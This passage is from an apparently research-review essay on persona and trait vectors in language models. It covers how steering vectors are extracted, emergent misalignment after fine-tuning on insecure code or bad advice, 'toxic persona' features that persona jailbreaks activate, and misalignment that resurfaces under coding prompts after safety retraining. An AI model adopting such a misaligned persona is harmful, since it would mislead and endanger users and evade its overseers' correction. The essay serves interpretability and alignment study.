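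A high projection can also mislead if capping produced it. In one conversation that Lu and colleagues replayed, the user told Qwen to be an information broker who helps with insider trading. With capping, the projection stayed in the Assistant's range and Qwen refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives, but it still played the broker. Danilov and colleagues found separate features in Gemma-3-4B for changes in behavior and changes in identity. Some make a role-played character behave more like the Assistant, for example by repeatedly offering help, while it keeps its own identity. Others bring back the Assistant itself to comment on the role from outside. A rise in the projection doesn't show which of these changes has happened.

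## How a trait vector is found and what fine-tuning does to it

Each trait vector represents one trait, such as evil or humour, and a model can score high on one and low on another. Trait vectors may therefore show more clearly than the assistant axis which character a model has moved towards.

### Contrastive extraction

The usual method for finding a trait vector comes from a 2025 study of persona vectors by Chen and colleagues. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as using five pairs of system prompts for each trait. One prompt in each pair calls for the trait and the other suppresses it. The model answers 20 questions under each of the ten prompts, which gives 200 replies.

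Another language model then judges whether each reply did what its prompt asked. *Persona Matters* (2026) follows Chen and colleagues in requiring at least 50 points out of 100 both for the trait and for coherence. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, keep a pair of replies only if the one meant to show the trait scores at least 50 for it and the other scores below 50. The researchers average the activations over the tokens of each remaining reply, at one layer, and subtract:

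trait vector = (average over replies showing the trait) − (average over replies suppressing it)

Suppose in the two-number toy model, the prompts for evil produce replies with activations (4, 5) and (6, 7), and the prompts for kindness produce (1, 3) and (3, 1). The averages are (5, 6) and (2, 2), so the trait vector is their difference, (3, 4). On a third question, the model refuses to play evil. The refusal has the activation (8, 0), and the matching kind reply has (2, 2). Without the filter to remove this refusal, the averages would be (6, 4) and (2, 2), and the vector would be (4, 2). This vector's cosine similarity with the filtered one is 0.89, because part of it reflects the difference between refusing and answering.

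Chen and colleagues applied the recipe to two small chat models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Chen's team extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making things up), and in supplementary analyses for optimism, impoliteness, apathy and humour. The team also found that these vectors could be used to predict and control the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning produced.

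The vector depends on how the researcher elicits the trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues couldn't use system prompts on base models, so they described a third person, Alex, who intends to cause harm, and asked what Alex would do. They compared several such methods and found that all of them produced vectors that steered the model, but each brought out a somewhat different side of the trait.

The judge also scores only text, so the filter selects replies that sound right. Sun and Zhang steered Qwen2.5-7B with an altruism vector while it played economic games. When the model had $100 to share with a stranger, it gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with it, so the vector changed decisions as well as wording. In a game about trusting a partner who had cheated before, steering toward forgiveness made the replies sound more forgiving to the judge, but the model's choices became less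 forgiving. It talked about rebuilding confidence but sent only about $30.

The opposite of a trait is not always at the other end of its vector. Pushing the model away from altruism had weak effects, and pushing hard made it offer more money in two of the games. Sun and Zhang suspect that selfishness and altruism may lie along different directions.

### The insecure-code experiment

Emergent misalignment is the main evidence that such directions matter outside the experiments that produce them. Beckmann and Butlin say that Betley found it by chance, after fine-tuning a model on insecure code for another project and asking it about its own alignment. Betley and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers containing security holes. The model praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code.

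How often it did so depended on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates as 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. Beckmann and Butlin give 50% of evaluation questions, which is hard to reconcile with either figure.

The effect is real, but many models don't show it. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o and then trained 12 open models on insecure code and, separately, on secure code. Insecure code made only two of them, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, significantly more misaligned in both of their training runs, and both models have over 200 billion parameters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a drop in alignment in four large models, including the newer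 Qwen3.5-397B. In the 14-billion-parameter model that Nadaf studied, insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time. The same code presented as teaching material did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, the reverse of the original finding.

Fine-tuning small models on harmful advice is more effective at causing broad misalignment than fine-tuning them on insecure code. Much of the evidence about how fine-tuning changes a model internally therefore comes from models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice.

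### The toxic persona and its neighbours

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the internal change. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations over pretraining text. They gave the model 44 prompts that might draw out bad behaviour, both before and after fine-tuning, and picked 1,000 features whose average activation had risen. They steered the original model with each feature and kept the ten that most strongly produced misalignment without making more than 10% of answers incoherent.

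The strongest feature was "toxic persona", which Marks and colleagues cite as support for a single representation. It was more active in every misaligned model the team examined than in any aligned one. It also activates on jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt a persona. Its activation rose substantially when as little as 5% of the training data was bad, even though the fine-tuned models still scored zero on the misalignment test.

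The other nine features make a single evil character less plausible. Several relate to sarcasm, and they cause different kinds of misbehaviour. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors. Each training set led to its own mixture of misbehaviour, and none matched the effect of any single feature.

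In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in four open models. Steering with one feature in Gemma 3 27B, which is active on attempts to turn the assistant into an "evil" version of itself, raised misalignment to 62%, while fine-tuning had reached 35% at most. As the control that the causal test requires, they also steered with features chosen at random from the same pool that fine-tuning had shifted. In three models, the random features produced coherent misalignment at average rates of 0.20% or less, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the features chosen by meaning.

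However, only a fifth of the chosen features induced misalignment at all. In Qwen and Gemma 2, turning down the feature that best induced misalignment didn't reliably remove misalignment from fine-tuned models. A feature that can induce misalignment may therefore not be the one through which fine-tuning caused it.

### One direction or several

In 2025, Soligo and colleagues found a misalignment vector without using a sparse autoencoder. They took a model that fine-tuning had misaligned and subtracted its average activation on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. As Wang and colleagues summarise the results, adding this vector to an aligned model made it misaligned, and removing it from many different misaligned models made them more aligned. Vectors from models trained on different harmful datasets were also very similar, with cosines mostly above 0.8, and Soligo and colleagues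 called the direction convergent.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They point out that the datasets behind the original result all had the same format, a user asking for advice. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the cosine between the medical and financial directions was 0.77, but between the medical and insecure-code directions it was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned. Format alone accounts for some of the gap. When the researchers rewrote the bad medical advice as code, the new direction had a cosine of only 0.46 with the old one in Qwen2.5-32B.

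Nadaf's results suggest the opposite. He had Qwen2.5-14B read the same replies twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing them as careful. Because the replies were identical, the difference in activations had to come from who was supposedly speaking. He did this in four domains, including code, and kept the four main directions of difference in each. The subspaces spanned by these directions overlapped about 650 times as much as random ones would.

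These findings can both be right. Li and colleagues compared models answering in their own words, so their directions may include a good deal of format and style, which Nadaf's method holds fixed. All the domains could still share a core, alongside a larger part specific to each dataset. But Nadaf has tested only one model and, unlike Li and colleagues, didn't extract his subspaces from fine-tuned models.

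He also showed that the shared persona subspace matters during training. Removing it from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. But the model also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour. The training may have worked entirely through the subspace, or the intervention may have stopped the model from learning anything that could generalise.

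### Fine-tuning as a constant push

Fine-tuning changes weights and steering changes activations, so it isn't obvious why one should resemble the other. Most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weight matrices alone and adds a small trainable correction to them. In the simplest case, the correction adds

b × ⟨a, x⟩

to a layer's output, where x is the layer's input and training sets the vectors a and b. The direction of the addition is always b. Only its size depends on the input.

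The size of the correction may hardly vary either. The two vectors from the discussion of base models, (100, 3) and (100, −3), share a large first component. With a = (0.002, 0), the product ⟨a, x⟩ is 0.2 for both. If b is the evil vector (3, 4), the correction adds (0.6, 0.8) in both cases, as a researcher would when steering. Beckmann and Butlin note more generally that fine-tuning is equivalent to steering whenever the added vector is constant and lies along an existing persona direction.

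Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one at OpenAI, found something close to this in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on tasks such as always choosing the risky option, using a LoRA correction to a single layer. They then recorded the vectors the correction added at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all pairs of these vectors had cosines close to 1 or −1, so the correction acted along a single line. Training one steering vector directly, without the LoRA, generalised as well or better on most tasks. They hypothesise that the model already represents the concept it is learning, and that both kinds of training find a vector pointing to it.

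None of their tasks was emergent misalignment, and repeated training runs could produce steering vectors with low cosine similarity to each other. One vector also isn't enough for some tasks. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), steering vectors nearly matched full fine-tuning on mathematics, and LoRA usually closed the remaining gap.

Emergent misalignment seems unlikely to change a model's character equally on every prompt. Li and colleagues measured how far 822 test prompts lay from the training data in the original model's activations. The fine-tuned model's answers were less evil on prompts that were further away, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that were only prompted to be evil did not show this pattern, and Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not a change of persona. That conclusion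 is slightly too strong, because the same internal shift could have different effects on different prompts, but the results do count against a complete switch to an evil character.

Attempts to undo the change show the same dependence on context. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI brought a misaligned GPT-4o almost back to normal with about 120 examples of secure code. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a GPT-4o trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless behaviour. It passed the standard test, but with a system prompt about coding it still gave misaligned answers to two of the eight questions. If the later training had cancelled a single vector, the misalignment would not have returned when the prompt mentioned code.

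### Whether the character is the cheaper route

Beckmann and Butlin, citing Turner and colleagues, argue that learning to write insecure code changes a model in other ways because adjusting a persona vector lowers the training loss (the model's prediction error) faster than learning the narrow behaviour alone. Security holes come in many forms, and learning each would take its own adjustment, whereas one shift towards a malicious programmer persona makes all of them more likely. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI add that reinforcement learning has the same effect. Its only feedback is a score for each answer, so the misaligned character must be easy to reach from very little information.

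*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. The researchers varied the learning schedule to see whether training could settle on a different solution. They found no strong case of a model that fitted the narrow data equally well and stayed better aligned, though other schedules or methods might still produce one.

Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training and found that, on average, 93% of the learning on the coding task came before any significant misalignment. This fits poorly with the theory that a change of character is the easiest way to learn the task, because we would then expect the change to come first. However, the internal change may come early and the visible misbehaviour late, which would fit the early rise in the toxic persona feature. Nadaf also found weak evidence for an early change.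 The first training step on insecure code shifted the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than a step on the same code in an educational setting, but a step on harmless chat shifted it further than either.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, from November 2026, still describes the reason for the broad generalisation as contested. The theory that broad generalisation is the easier route is plausible for large updates that continue after the model has learned the task, but Schreiber and Goldstein's results suggest that the model can learn much of the task without taking that route.

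### The heads that carry a persona

Izawa and colleagues traced the control of persona to a handful of attention heads, the parts of a layer that copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. They extracted trait vectors at many points inside Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and found that the direction changed sharply after one attention layer, then stayed much the same. To find the heads responsible, they scored each head by the dot product of its contribution and the layer's total trait vector. For example, if three heads contribute (2, 2), (1, 2) and (0, 0) to a total of (3, 4), their scores are 14, 11 and 0.

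In each model, the same three heads in one layer scored highest for all six traits tested, including evil, sycophancy, humour and passion. Izawa and colleagues call them style modulation heads. When they switched off the high-scoring heads in Qwen's layer 20 and then in two other layers, prompts calling for a trait had much less effect, but the text stayed coherent and scores on a general knowledge test held steady. Switching off random heads did not reduce the prompts' effect in this way. Steering only the style modulation heads also gave the best balance between trait expression and coherence in 11 of 12 comparisons for Qwen and 9 of 12 for Llama.

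These heads may only transmit a character rather than store it. The experiments used system prompts to set the trait, and attention heads bring information from a prompt into the reply. Two traits can share a head and still be separate, because one head can carry evil in one direction and humour in another. In a fine-tuned model, there may be no prompt to read the character from. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) studies this case in three misaligned versions of a small Qwen model, and treats finding the same heads in each as separate from showing that they do the same job.

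Izawa and colleagues found such heads spread over several layers in the larger models Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-30B, rather than three heads in one layer.

### A character as a list of levels

Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026) describe a model's character by a list of trait levels in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models with Internal Activations*. They use the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. For each, they measure how far the model's average activation under a neutral prompt lies along the way from the suppressed average to the expressed one:

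share = ⟨neutral − low, high − low⟩ / ⟨high − low, high − low⟩

For evil in the toy model, low is (2, 2) and high is (5, 6). A neutral average of (2.75, 3) gives (0.75 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 25 = 0.25. If the judge's average scores were 5 for the kind replies and 85 for the evil ones, the model's level of evil would be a quarter of the way from 5 to 85, which is 25. Repeating this for each trait gives a five-number profile of the model, which Ma and colleagues found more stable under rewording than the results of a questionnaire.

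A list of trait levels can distinguish a pirate from a ghost at the same distance from the Assistant if it includes a trait on which they differ. But it treats every combination of levels as equally possible, including a character that is maximally evil, kind to strangers and scrupulously honest. Fine-tuning doesn't change traits that independently. Beckmann and Butlin report that Chen and colleagues' vectors shifted together during fine-tuning, and a model trained only on bad car-repair advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money. The vectors may overlap, so that a push along one is partly a push along the others, or something else in the network may shift them all. A list of levels can't show which of these explains why the traits change together.

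## Whether the trait vectors are separate from one another

The trait vectors that researchers have measured lie somewhere between perpendicular and parallel. If they were all perpendicular to one another, moving along one would leave the readings on the others unchanged, and a character could be a bundle of independent parts. Vectors that all pointed the same way would represent a single trait under different names.

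### The angles between the Big Five vectors

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, made one vector for each of the Big Five traits. They didn't prompt the model to play the traits, as Chen and colleagues had done. Instead, they ran it on replies from an existing dataset that labels each reply as high or low on a trait. They then subtracted one average from the other as usual, but used only the last token of each reply and combined several layers into one vector per trait. These are the cosines between the five vectors in a single model, which they don't name:

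| | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.334 | | | |
| Extraversion | 0.246 | 0.036 | | |
| Neuroticism | −0.554 | −0.411 | −0.456 | |
| Openness | 0.373 | 0.334 | 0.682 | −0.479 |

Only conscientiousness and extraversion come close to the near-zero cosine of two random directions.

All four negative cosines involve neuroticism, and their sign depends only on which end of the trait it is named after. If we reverse the neuroticism vector and call it emotional stability, all ten cosines become positive, with an average of 0.39.

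The first principal component here is the direction with the largest total squared cosine to the five trait vectors, and that total measures how closely they align with a single direction. The total would be 1 if the vectors were perpendicular and 5 if they were identical. In this table it is about 2.60, the largest eigenvalue of the five-by-five grid of cosines with 1s on the diagonal. The component's cosines with the individual vectors are roughly 0.69 for agreeableness, 0.54 for conscientiousness, 0.70 for extraversion, 0.82 for emotional stability and 0.82 for openness. It therefore accounts for 52% of the total squared length of the five vectors, compared with 20% if they were perpendicular.

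Bhandari and colleagues ran their own principal component analysis on four models and found that three components accounted for 93% to 96% of the variation among the five trait vectors. They conclude that the traits share a low-dimensional subspace. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the standard analysis subtracts the mean first, after which any five vectors fit into four dimensions. Three components would account for 75% of the variation even if the five vectors were perpendicular and equally long.

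The 52% describes how similar the directions of the trait vectors are in one network. It should not be read as a general factor, the psychologist's term for one dimension behind many measures that rise and fall together across people, because the table has no data on people or characters. The cosine of 0.68 between extraversion and openness means only that their vectors point in similar directions, not that outgoing people tend to be curious, as a correlation of 0.68 would.

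Two trait vectors can be perpendicular even when characters' readings on them correlate perfectly. Suppose three characters in the toy model have activations (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). Each character has the same reading on the direction (1, 0) as on the perpendicular direction (0, 1), so the two sets of readings correlate perfectly. To get the equivalent of a correlation between human traits, a researcher would have to measure many characters and compare their readings, and the result would depend on which characters they chose.

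### Forcing the vectors apart

Bhandari and colleagues forced all five trait directions to be perpendicular. This reduced the dependence between traits but made steering much weaker, so the overlap is probably not only noise. As a compromise, they separated only pairs with a cosine above 0.5. They suggest that some traits rely on shared meaning that the model needs to write coherently, and that removing it pushes activations away from those the model normally produces.

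Geometry alone would make steering somewhat weaker once the overlap between trait vectors is removed. The openness vector has a cosine of 0.682 with extraversion. Subtracting the part that lies along extraversion leaves a remainder of length √(1 − 0.682²), or 0.73. After rescaling to full length, this remainder has a cosine of 0.73 with the original openness vector, so a push of the same size moves the model only 73% as far in the original direction. The researchers give no figures for the drop, so it isn't clear whether steering weakened more than this. The result suggests that the shared part contributes to the steering effect, but it doesn't show whether that part is the same for all the traits or differs from pair to pair.

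In a follow-up, *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, three of the same researchers (Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, 2026) compared unconstrained vectors with partly and fully separated ones in two model families. They concluded that the traits occupy a "slightly coupled subspace". According to Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, the follow-up also showed that perpendicular vectors can still have linked effects on behaviour. Even if a vector is perpendicular to the others at the layer where the researcher adds it, later layers can connect it to other traits.

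Comparing vectors in pairs may also understate how much they depend on one another, because a vector can look fairly independent of each of the others and still depend heavily on all of them combined. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) describes several families of directions that change how a model answers questions about itself. When the researchers removed the other families one at a time, the Big Five directions kept 76% of their effect on average and the risk-taking directions kept 72%. When they removed the other families together, the Big Five directions kept 33% and the risk-taking directions kept 7%.

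### Adding and subtracting traits

The case for separate traits comes mainly from *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). They used Chen and colleagues' method to extract ten vectors from Qwen2.5-7B, one for each end of each Big Five trait, such as outgoing and solitary. They describe these vectors as approximately orthogonal and adjust personality by doing arithmetic on them. Multiplying a vector by a larger number strengthens the trait, adding two vectors combines traits, and subtracting one suppresses it.

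Adding and subtracting trait vectors often changes the traits as expected. Adding the outgoing and compassionate vectors raised both extraversion and agreeableness on an adapted personality questionnaire, while subtracting the compassionate vector from the outgoing one kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness. In a more careful test, Feng and colleagues held the strength of the outgoing vector constant and varied that of the compassionate vector from −1 to 2. For each unit increase, agreeableness rose by about 5 points on a 100-point scale and extraversion by about 0.6.

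This was the only pair they tested in that way, and it may be a favourable one, since agreeableness and extraversion had the second-smallest overlap in the Big Five table. Several of their other vectors are far from perpendicular:

- Calm and dependable have a cosine of 0.751.
- Calm and careless have a cosine of −0.714.
- Outgoing and careless have a cosine of 0.635.
- Nervous and careless have a cosine of 0.601.

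Feng and colleagues attribute these values to patterns and stereotypes in the training text, such as people often describing a calm person as reliable.

Nervous and careless overlap in both studies, since the earlier table gave a cosine of −0.411 between neuroticism and conscientiousness. But an overlap of 0.635 between outgoing and careless should mean that extraversion and conscientiousness point clearly away from each other, and in the earlier table they were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.036. The two studies used different texts, different extraction methods and probably different models, any of which could explain the discrepancy. Trait vectors therefore don't always link extraversion with carelessness.

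The strong negative cosines between opposite ends of a trait, such as solitary and outgoing, are less informative because the two vectors come from nearly the same subtraction, done in reverse.

Feng and colleagues tested whether overlap matters in practice by steering with only the nervous vector. At a strength of 2, the nervousness score rose from 13.0 to 96.8 and the carelessness score rose from 2.8 to 18.2. The 15.4-point rise in carelessness was 18% as large as the 83.8-point rise in nervousness.

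This is much less than we would expect from the angle. If the two vectors have similar lengths, a push of 2 along the nervous vector includes a push of about 1.2 along the careless vector. A push of only 1 along the careless vector itself raised carelessness to 83.8, so the component the two vectors share evidently isn't what makes the model careless. Traits can therefore behave fairly separately even when their vectors have a cosine of 0.6. This supports Feng and colleagues' practical claim, although "approximately orthogonal" is a generous description of their vectors.

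They also found that side effects add up. The inventive vector raised carelessness by 0.7 points and the nervous vector raised it by 7.7. Together they raised it by 8.4, from 2.8 to 11.2, which is exactly the sum of the separate increases. This helps predict the effect of combining vectors, but it isn't evidence that the traits are separate, because vectors that point in nearly the same direction also add. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 0.96 and sum to (7, 7).

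*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) identifies interference between vectors as the main obstacle to steering several traits at once. It proposes extracting each new vector from activations already steered by the earlier ones, which reduces the interference. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of 53 traits, found that the outcome of combining two vectors depended on whether each trait was already the model's default. A model that is already respectful has little room to become more so. If steering another trait seems to have no effect on its respectfulness, that may only be because the score was already near its maximum.

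Zai and colleagues tested composition by extracting a vector directly for two traits at once and then trying to rebuild it from the two single-trait vectors. Their traits were the eight "cognitive functions" of Jung's theory of personality. The theory has little support in current psychology, but they use the functions only as labels. For each trait or pair of traits, they had the model play the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring fictional characters, then took the difference between the two groups' averages.

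The best combination of the matching single vectors for a joint vector of length 1 left a remainder with an average length of 0.38 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.35 in Qwen3-8B and 0.19 in Gemma-3-4B. With single vectors for two unrelated functions, the remainder was 0.77, 0.77 and 0.38, and with a random target it was 1.00. The squared length is the share of the joint vector left unexplained, so in Llama the matching vectors leave about 14% unexplained and the unrelated vectors about 59%.

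Most of a joint vector is thus the sum of its parts, which favours the view that a character is a bundle of traits. But this agreement may come partly from how the characters were selected, because a character who ranks at the top for the sum of two scores is likely to rank high on each. More importantly here, two vectors for unrelated functions still explain about 41% of the target in Llama, so vectors for different functions have a good deal in common.

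Some of the common part could come from the questionnaire, because a character who tends to agree with items regardless of their content scores higher on all eight functions. The model answers each item from 1 to 5 while playing the character, and the formula gives 70% of the weight to items that count towards a function and 30% to items that count against it. A character who strongly agrees with everything therefore scores 70 out of 100 on every function, and one who strongly disagrees with everything scores 30.

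### Why angles don't predict side effects

The angle was a poor guide to behaviour in the case of the nervous vector. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases systematically in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They scored 67 behaviours, from conciseness to refusal, in two Gemma models and Qwen2.5-7B. They steered each model with about 50 vectors, each at five strengths, and measured the effect on all the other behaviours.

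Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a side effect. Random directions hardly changed anything, so these effects weren't just the result of disturbing the model. But even the best of several measures of similarity between vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

The cosine between two trait vectors is the same in both directions, so it can't correctly describe the side effects of steering when they differ by direction. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, while steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of traits with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs like this.

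The side effects were also strongly related to one another. A single pattern, running from elaboration to terseness, accounted for about 64% of the variation in the whole table of effects. Steering that made the model explain more also made it take more initiative and be less concise. In unsteered replies, the largest pattern accounted for only 9% to 10% of the variation, so the traits vary much more independently when the model isn't steered. Part of the apparent link between two traits may therefore be a common reaction to steering.

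The choice of traits also affects the result, as the choice of roles did for the assistant axis. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports a search for five independent directions in an AI agent's behaviour. The search found one dominant axis, from asking the user to acting without asking, with smaller variations for each trait. All five traits concerned how an agent acts, so a common axis is not very surprising.

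### What fine-tuned models have in common

Chen and colleagues' vectors moved together during fine-tuning, possibly because the vectors overlapped. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, measured the effects of fine-tuning directly. In one experiment, they trained 24 copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, each to show a different trait. They then ran every copy on the same 50 neutral prompts and recorded how far its average activation at one layer had moved from the original model's.

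The 24 models form 276 pairs, and in every pair the cosine between the two models' shifts was positive, ranging from 0.09 to 0.84. Every model had moved partly in the same direction, whatever trait it had learned. This shared drift made up about 52% of the length of each shift. If the rest of each shift pointed in an unrelated direction, the drift alone would give two typical models a cosine of about 0.27 (0.52 × 0.52).

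Drift could hide an opposition between traits. Suppose training for kindness moves the toy model by (3, 2) and training for spite moves it by (3, −2). The cosine is 0.38, so the two traits look alike. Subtracting the average shift, (3, 0), leaves (0, 2) and (0, −2), which point in exactly opposite directions.

When Hunter and colleagues performed this subtraction on the real shifts, traits that were opposites in behaviour, such as caring about humans and acquiring resources, were no more opposed in the activations than random pairs (p = 0.68). They had also sorted the traits into six behavioural factors, groups of traits that tended to change together. Only the empathy factor also appeared in the activations more clearly than expected by chance.

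This experiment used an earlier version of their dataset. In the final version, the researchers found three behavioural factors instead of six, and these agreed closely across three models. They haven't compared the new factors with activations, so the mismatch may partly reflect a poor choice of the original six. The measurement also uses one average over neutral prompts, where a trait such as spite may hardly show.

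The cause of the drift is uncertain. In the main experiments, Qwen3.5-9B's behaviour drifted towards that of its own base model, which suggests that almost any fine-tuning undoes some post-training. That can't explain the shared direction in the activation experiment, because those 24 models started from a base model. They may all have learned to answer like a chat assistant, or picked up the style of the model that wrote the training replies. An early experiment with Llama-3.1-8B makes the second explanation plausible. Hunter and colleagues trained it on replies that weren't meant to show any trait, and its traits moved towards those of the model that wrote the replies. The correlation was 0.90 for replies written by Qwen3-8B and 0.71 for those by gpt-4.1-mini, but no better than chance for those by a third model.

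### Shared meaning and by-products of the method

For fine-tuned models, most of the overlap looks like a by-product of training. It is present in every pair of traits, and removing it reveals no opposition between them. Behavioural evidence also suggests this. Hunter and colleagues used the average effect of training on all the other traits to predict how training on one trait would change another. These predictions had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the results, compared with 0.32 for predictions based on how the traits go together in people. Training for cooperation made models less agreeable, although the human pattern implies it would make them more agreeable.

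The researchers made the Big Five vectors differently, by subtracting replies low in a trait from replies high in it. This cancels whatever both sets share, including a general style, whereas subtracting an original model from its fine-tuned version keeps everything that training changed. A by-product that entered all five vectors equally would also tend to raise all ten cosines between them together. With neuroticism reversed, the cosines range from 0.036 to 0.682, so most of the overlap seems to be specific to particular pairs.

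Shared meaning is a natural explanation for such pairs. For example, when Bhandari and colleagues steered Llama-3-8B away from conscientiousness and asked about writing an essay, the model's reply included a plan to copy from the internet, worry about failing and a complaint that its brain hurt. A reader could score that reply as highly neurotic. But the same link might come from the dataset, if whoever wrote its careless replies also made them sound distressed. The disagreement over outgoing and careless suggests that at least some overlaps depend on the material or the method. Shared meaning may well account for a large part of the Big Five overlap, but none of these experiments can measure how much.

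Extracting the same traits in the same model from several independently written datasets would help to show why the trait vectors overlap. The overlap should persist across the datasets if it comes from the model's own concepts, but not if it comes from a writer's habits. Nadaf's method of keeping the replies identical would be a stricter control.

Another control is to compute a vector for a sham trait, using two sets of replies that differ in something unrelated to personality, such as whether they mention the weather. If this vector also lies partly along the first component of the Big Five vectors, that component partly reflects something other than personality.

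Hunter and colleagues already have most of what they need to measure how much of the drift in fine-tuning comes from training itself. They trained three copies of each of their main models on data that wasn't meant to teach any trait, and compared the effects on behaviour. They could also record these copies' activations and subtract their average shift from the 24 trait shifts. Anything the 24 shifts still had in common would more likely be something the traits share.

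## Whether steering can single out one direction

Most of the evidence that the assistant axis and the trait vectors matter comes from steering, which usually changes the character roughly as researchers expect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that such results can't show which direction the model uses, because infinitely many others would have the same effect. They call steering vectors non-identifiable for this reason.

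### The null-space argument

A model's outputs are logits, one score for each token that could come next. For a small push, the change in the logits is roughly proportional to the push:

change in logits ≈ α × J × v

Here v is the steering vector, α is the strength and J is the Jacobian, a table of how much each logit changes with each number in the activation. The null space of J is the set of vectors v₀ that have no effect on the logits, meaning J × v₀ = 0. Adding such a vector to v doesn't change the effect of steering on the logits, because J × (v + v₀) = J × v. The paper's main proposition is that every steering vector has infinitely many equivalents that point in other directions.

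Suppose a model's internal state consists of two numbers, and its output depends only on the first. Steering with (1, 0) then has exactly the same effect as steering with (1, 7), although the two vectors are 82 degrees apart. The same is true of (1, 2) and (1, −2), whose cosine similarity is −0.6. Testing more prompts wouldn't help a researcher choose between the vectors in either pair if the output never depends on the second number.

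The algebra is right, but an actual model's Jacobian may have no null space. It has about 50,000 rows, one for each token in the vocabulary, and only about 4,000 columns, so the logits could respond at least slightly to every direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath expect far fewer directions to matter in practice, and estimate 57 out of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B and 139 out of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B. However, they based these estimates on how activations vary over 200 prompts, not on the Jacobian. If each prompt supplied one activation, the 200 activations could differ along at most 199 directions. They would then show no variation in at least 90% of Qwen's space, even if the logits were sensitive to changes there.

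Their second argument doesn't depend on a null space. One can transform a network's activations and undo the transformation in the weights that read them, as in the rotation that Elhage and colleagues described. A steering vector transformed in the same way has different numbers but the same effect. But the two vectors belong to versions of the network with different weights, so the argument doesn't provide a second vector for the version a researcher is studying.

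An approximate form of the claim is still plausible. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the output probably responds only weakly to very many directions, and adding one of them to a steering vector would change little.

### Equal scores without a baseline

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested their claim on the same two models with five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they extracted a vector from contrasting prompts, added a random vector perpendicular to it, and compared how strongly the text showed the trait with and without the addition. The mean effect size was 0.119 in one model and 0.131 in the other. Effect size here is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, and researchers usually treat anything below 0.2 as negligible. Venkatesh and Kurapath also report that steering vectors with cosines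 between −0.54 and 0.32 produced similar scores.

Two vectors can score alike because both steer equally well or because neither steers at all. The unsteered score would show which is true, but the researchers give it only as the zero-strength point on a graph. This baseline matters because steering often fails. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compares vectors made with seven types of prompt and reports that all seven had a positive effect on average, but that the effect varied widely between samples and was often the opposite of the one intended.

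An earlier version of Venkatesh and Kurapath's paper contains a strong hint that the vectors barely worked. In that version, they also steered with the perpendicular vector alone. They measured its efficacy at 95.6% to 101.5% of the trait vector's and took this as evidence that many directions are equivalent. But on their own theory, a null-space vector like this one should do nothing when added alone, so the trait vector probably did almost nothing either.

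For example, if unsteered text and both kinds of steered text all score 0.90 for formality, the ratio between the two steered scores is 100% even though steering hasn't changed the score. The real scores may well have been about that high. The researchers equate a difference of 0.022 with less than 2.5% of the formality score, which implies scores of at least 0.88 out of 1, with little room to increase.

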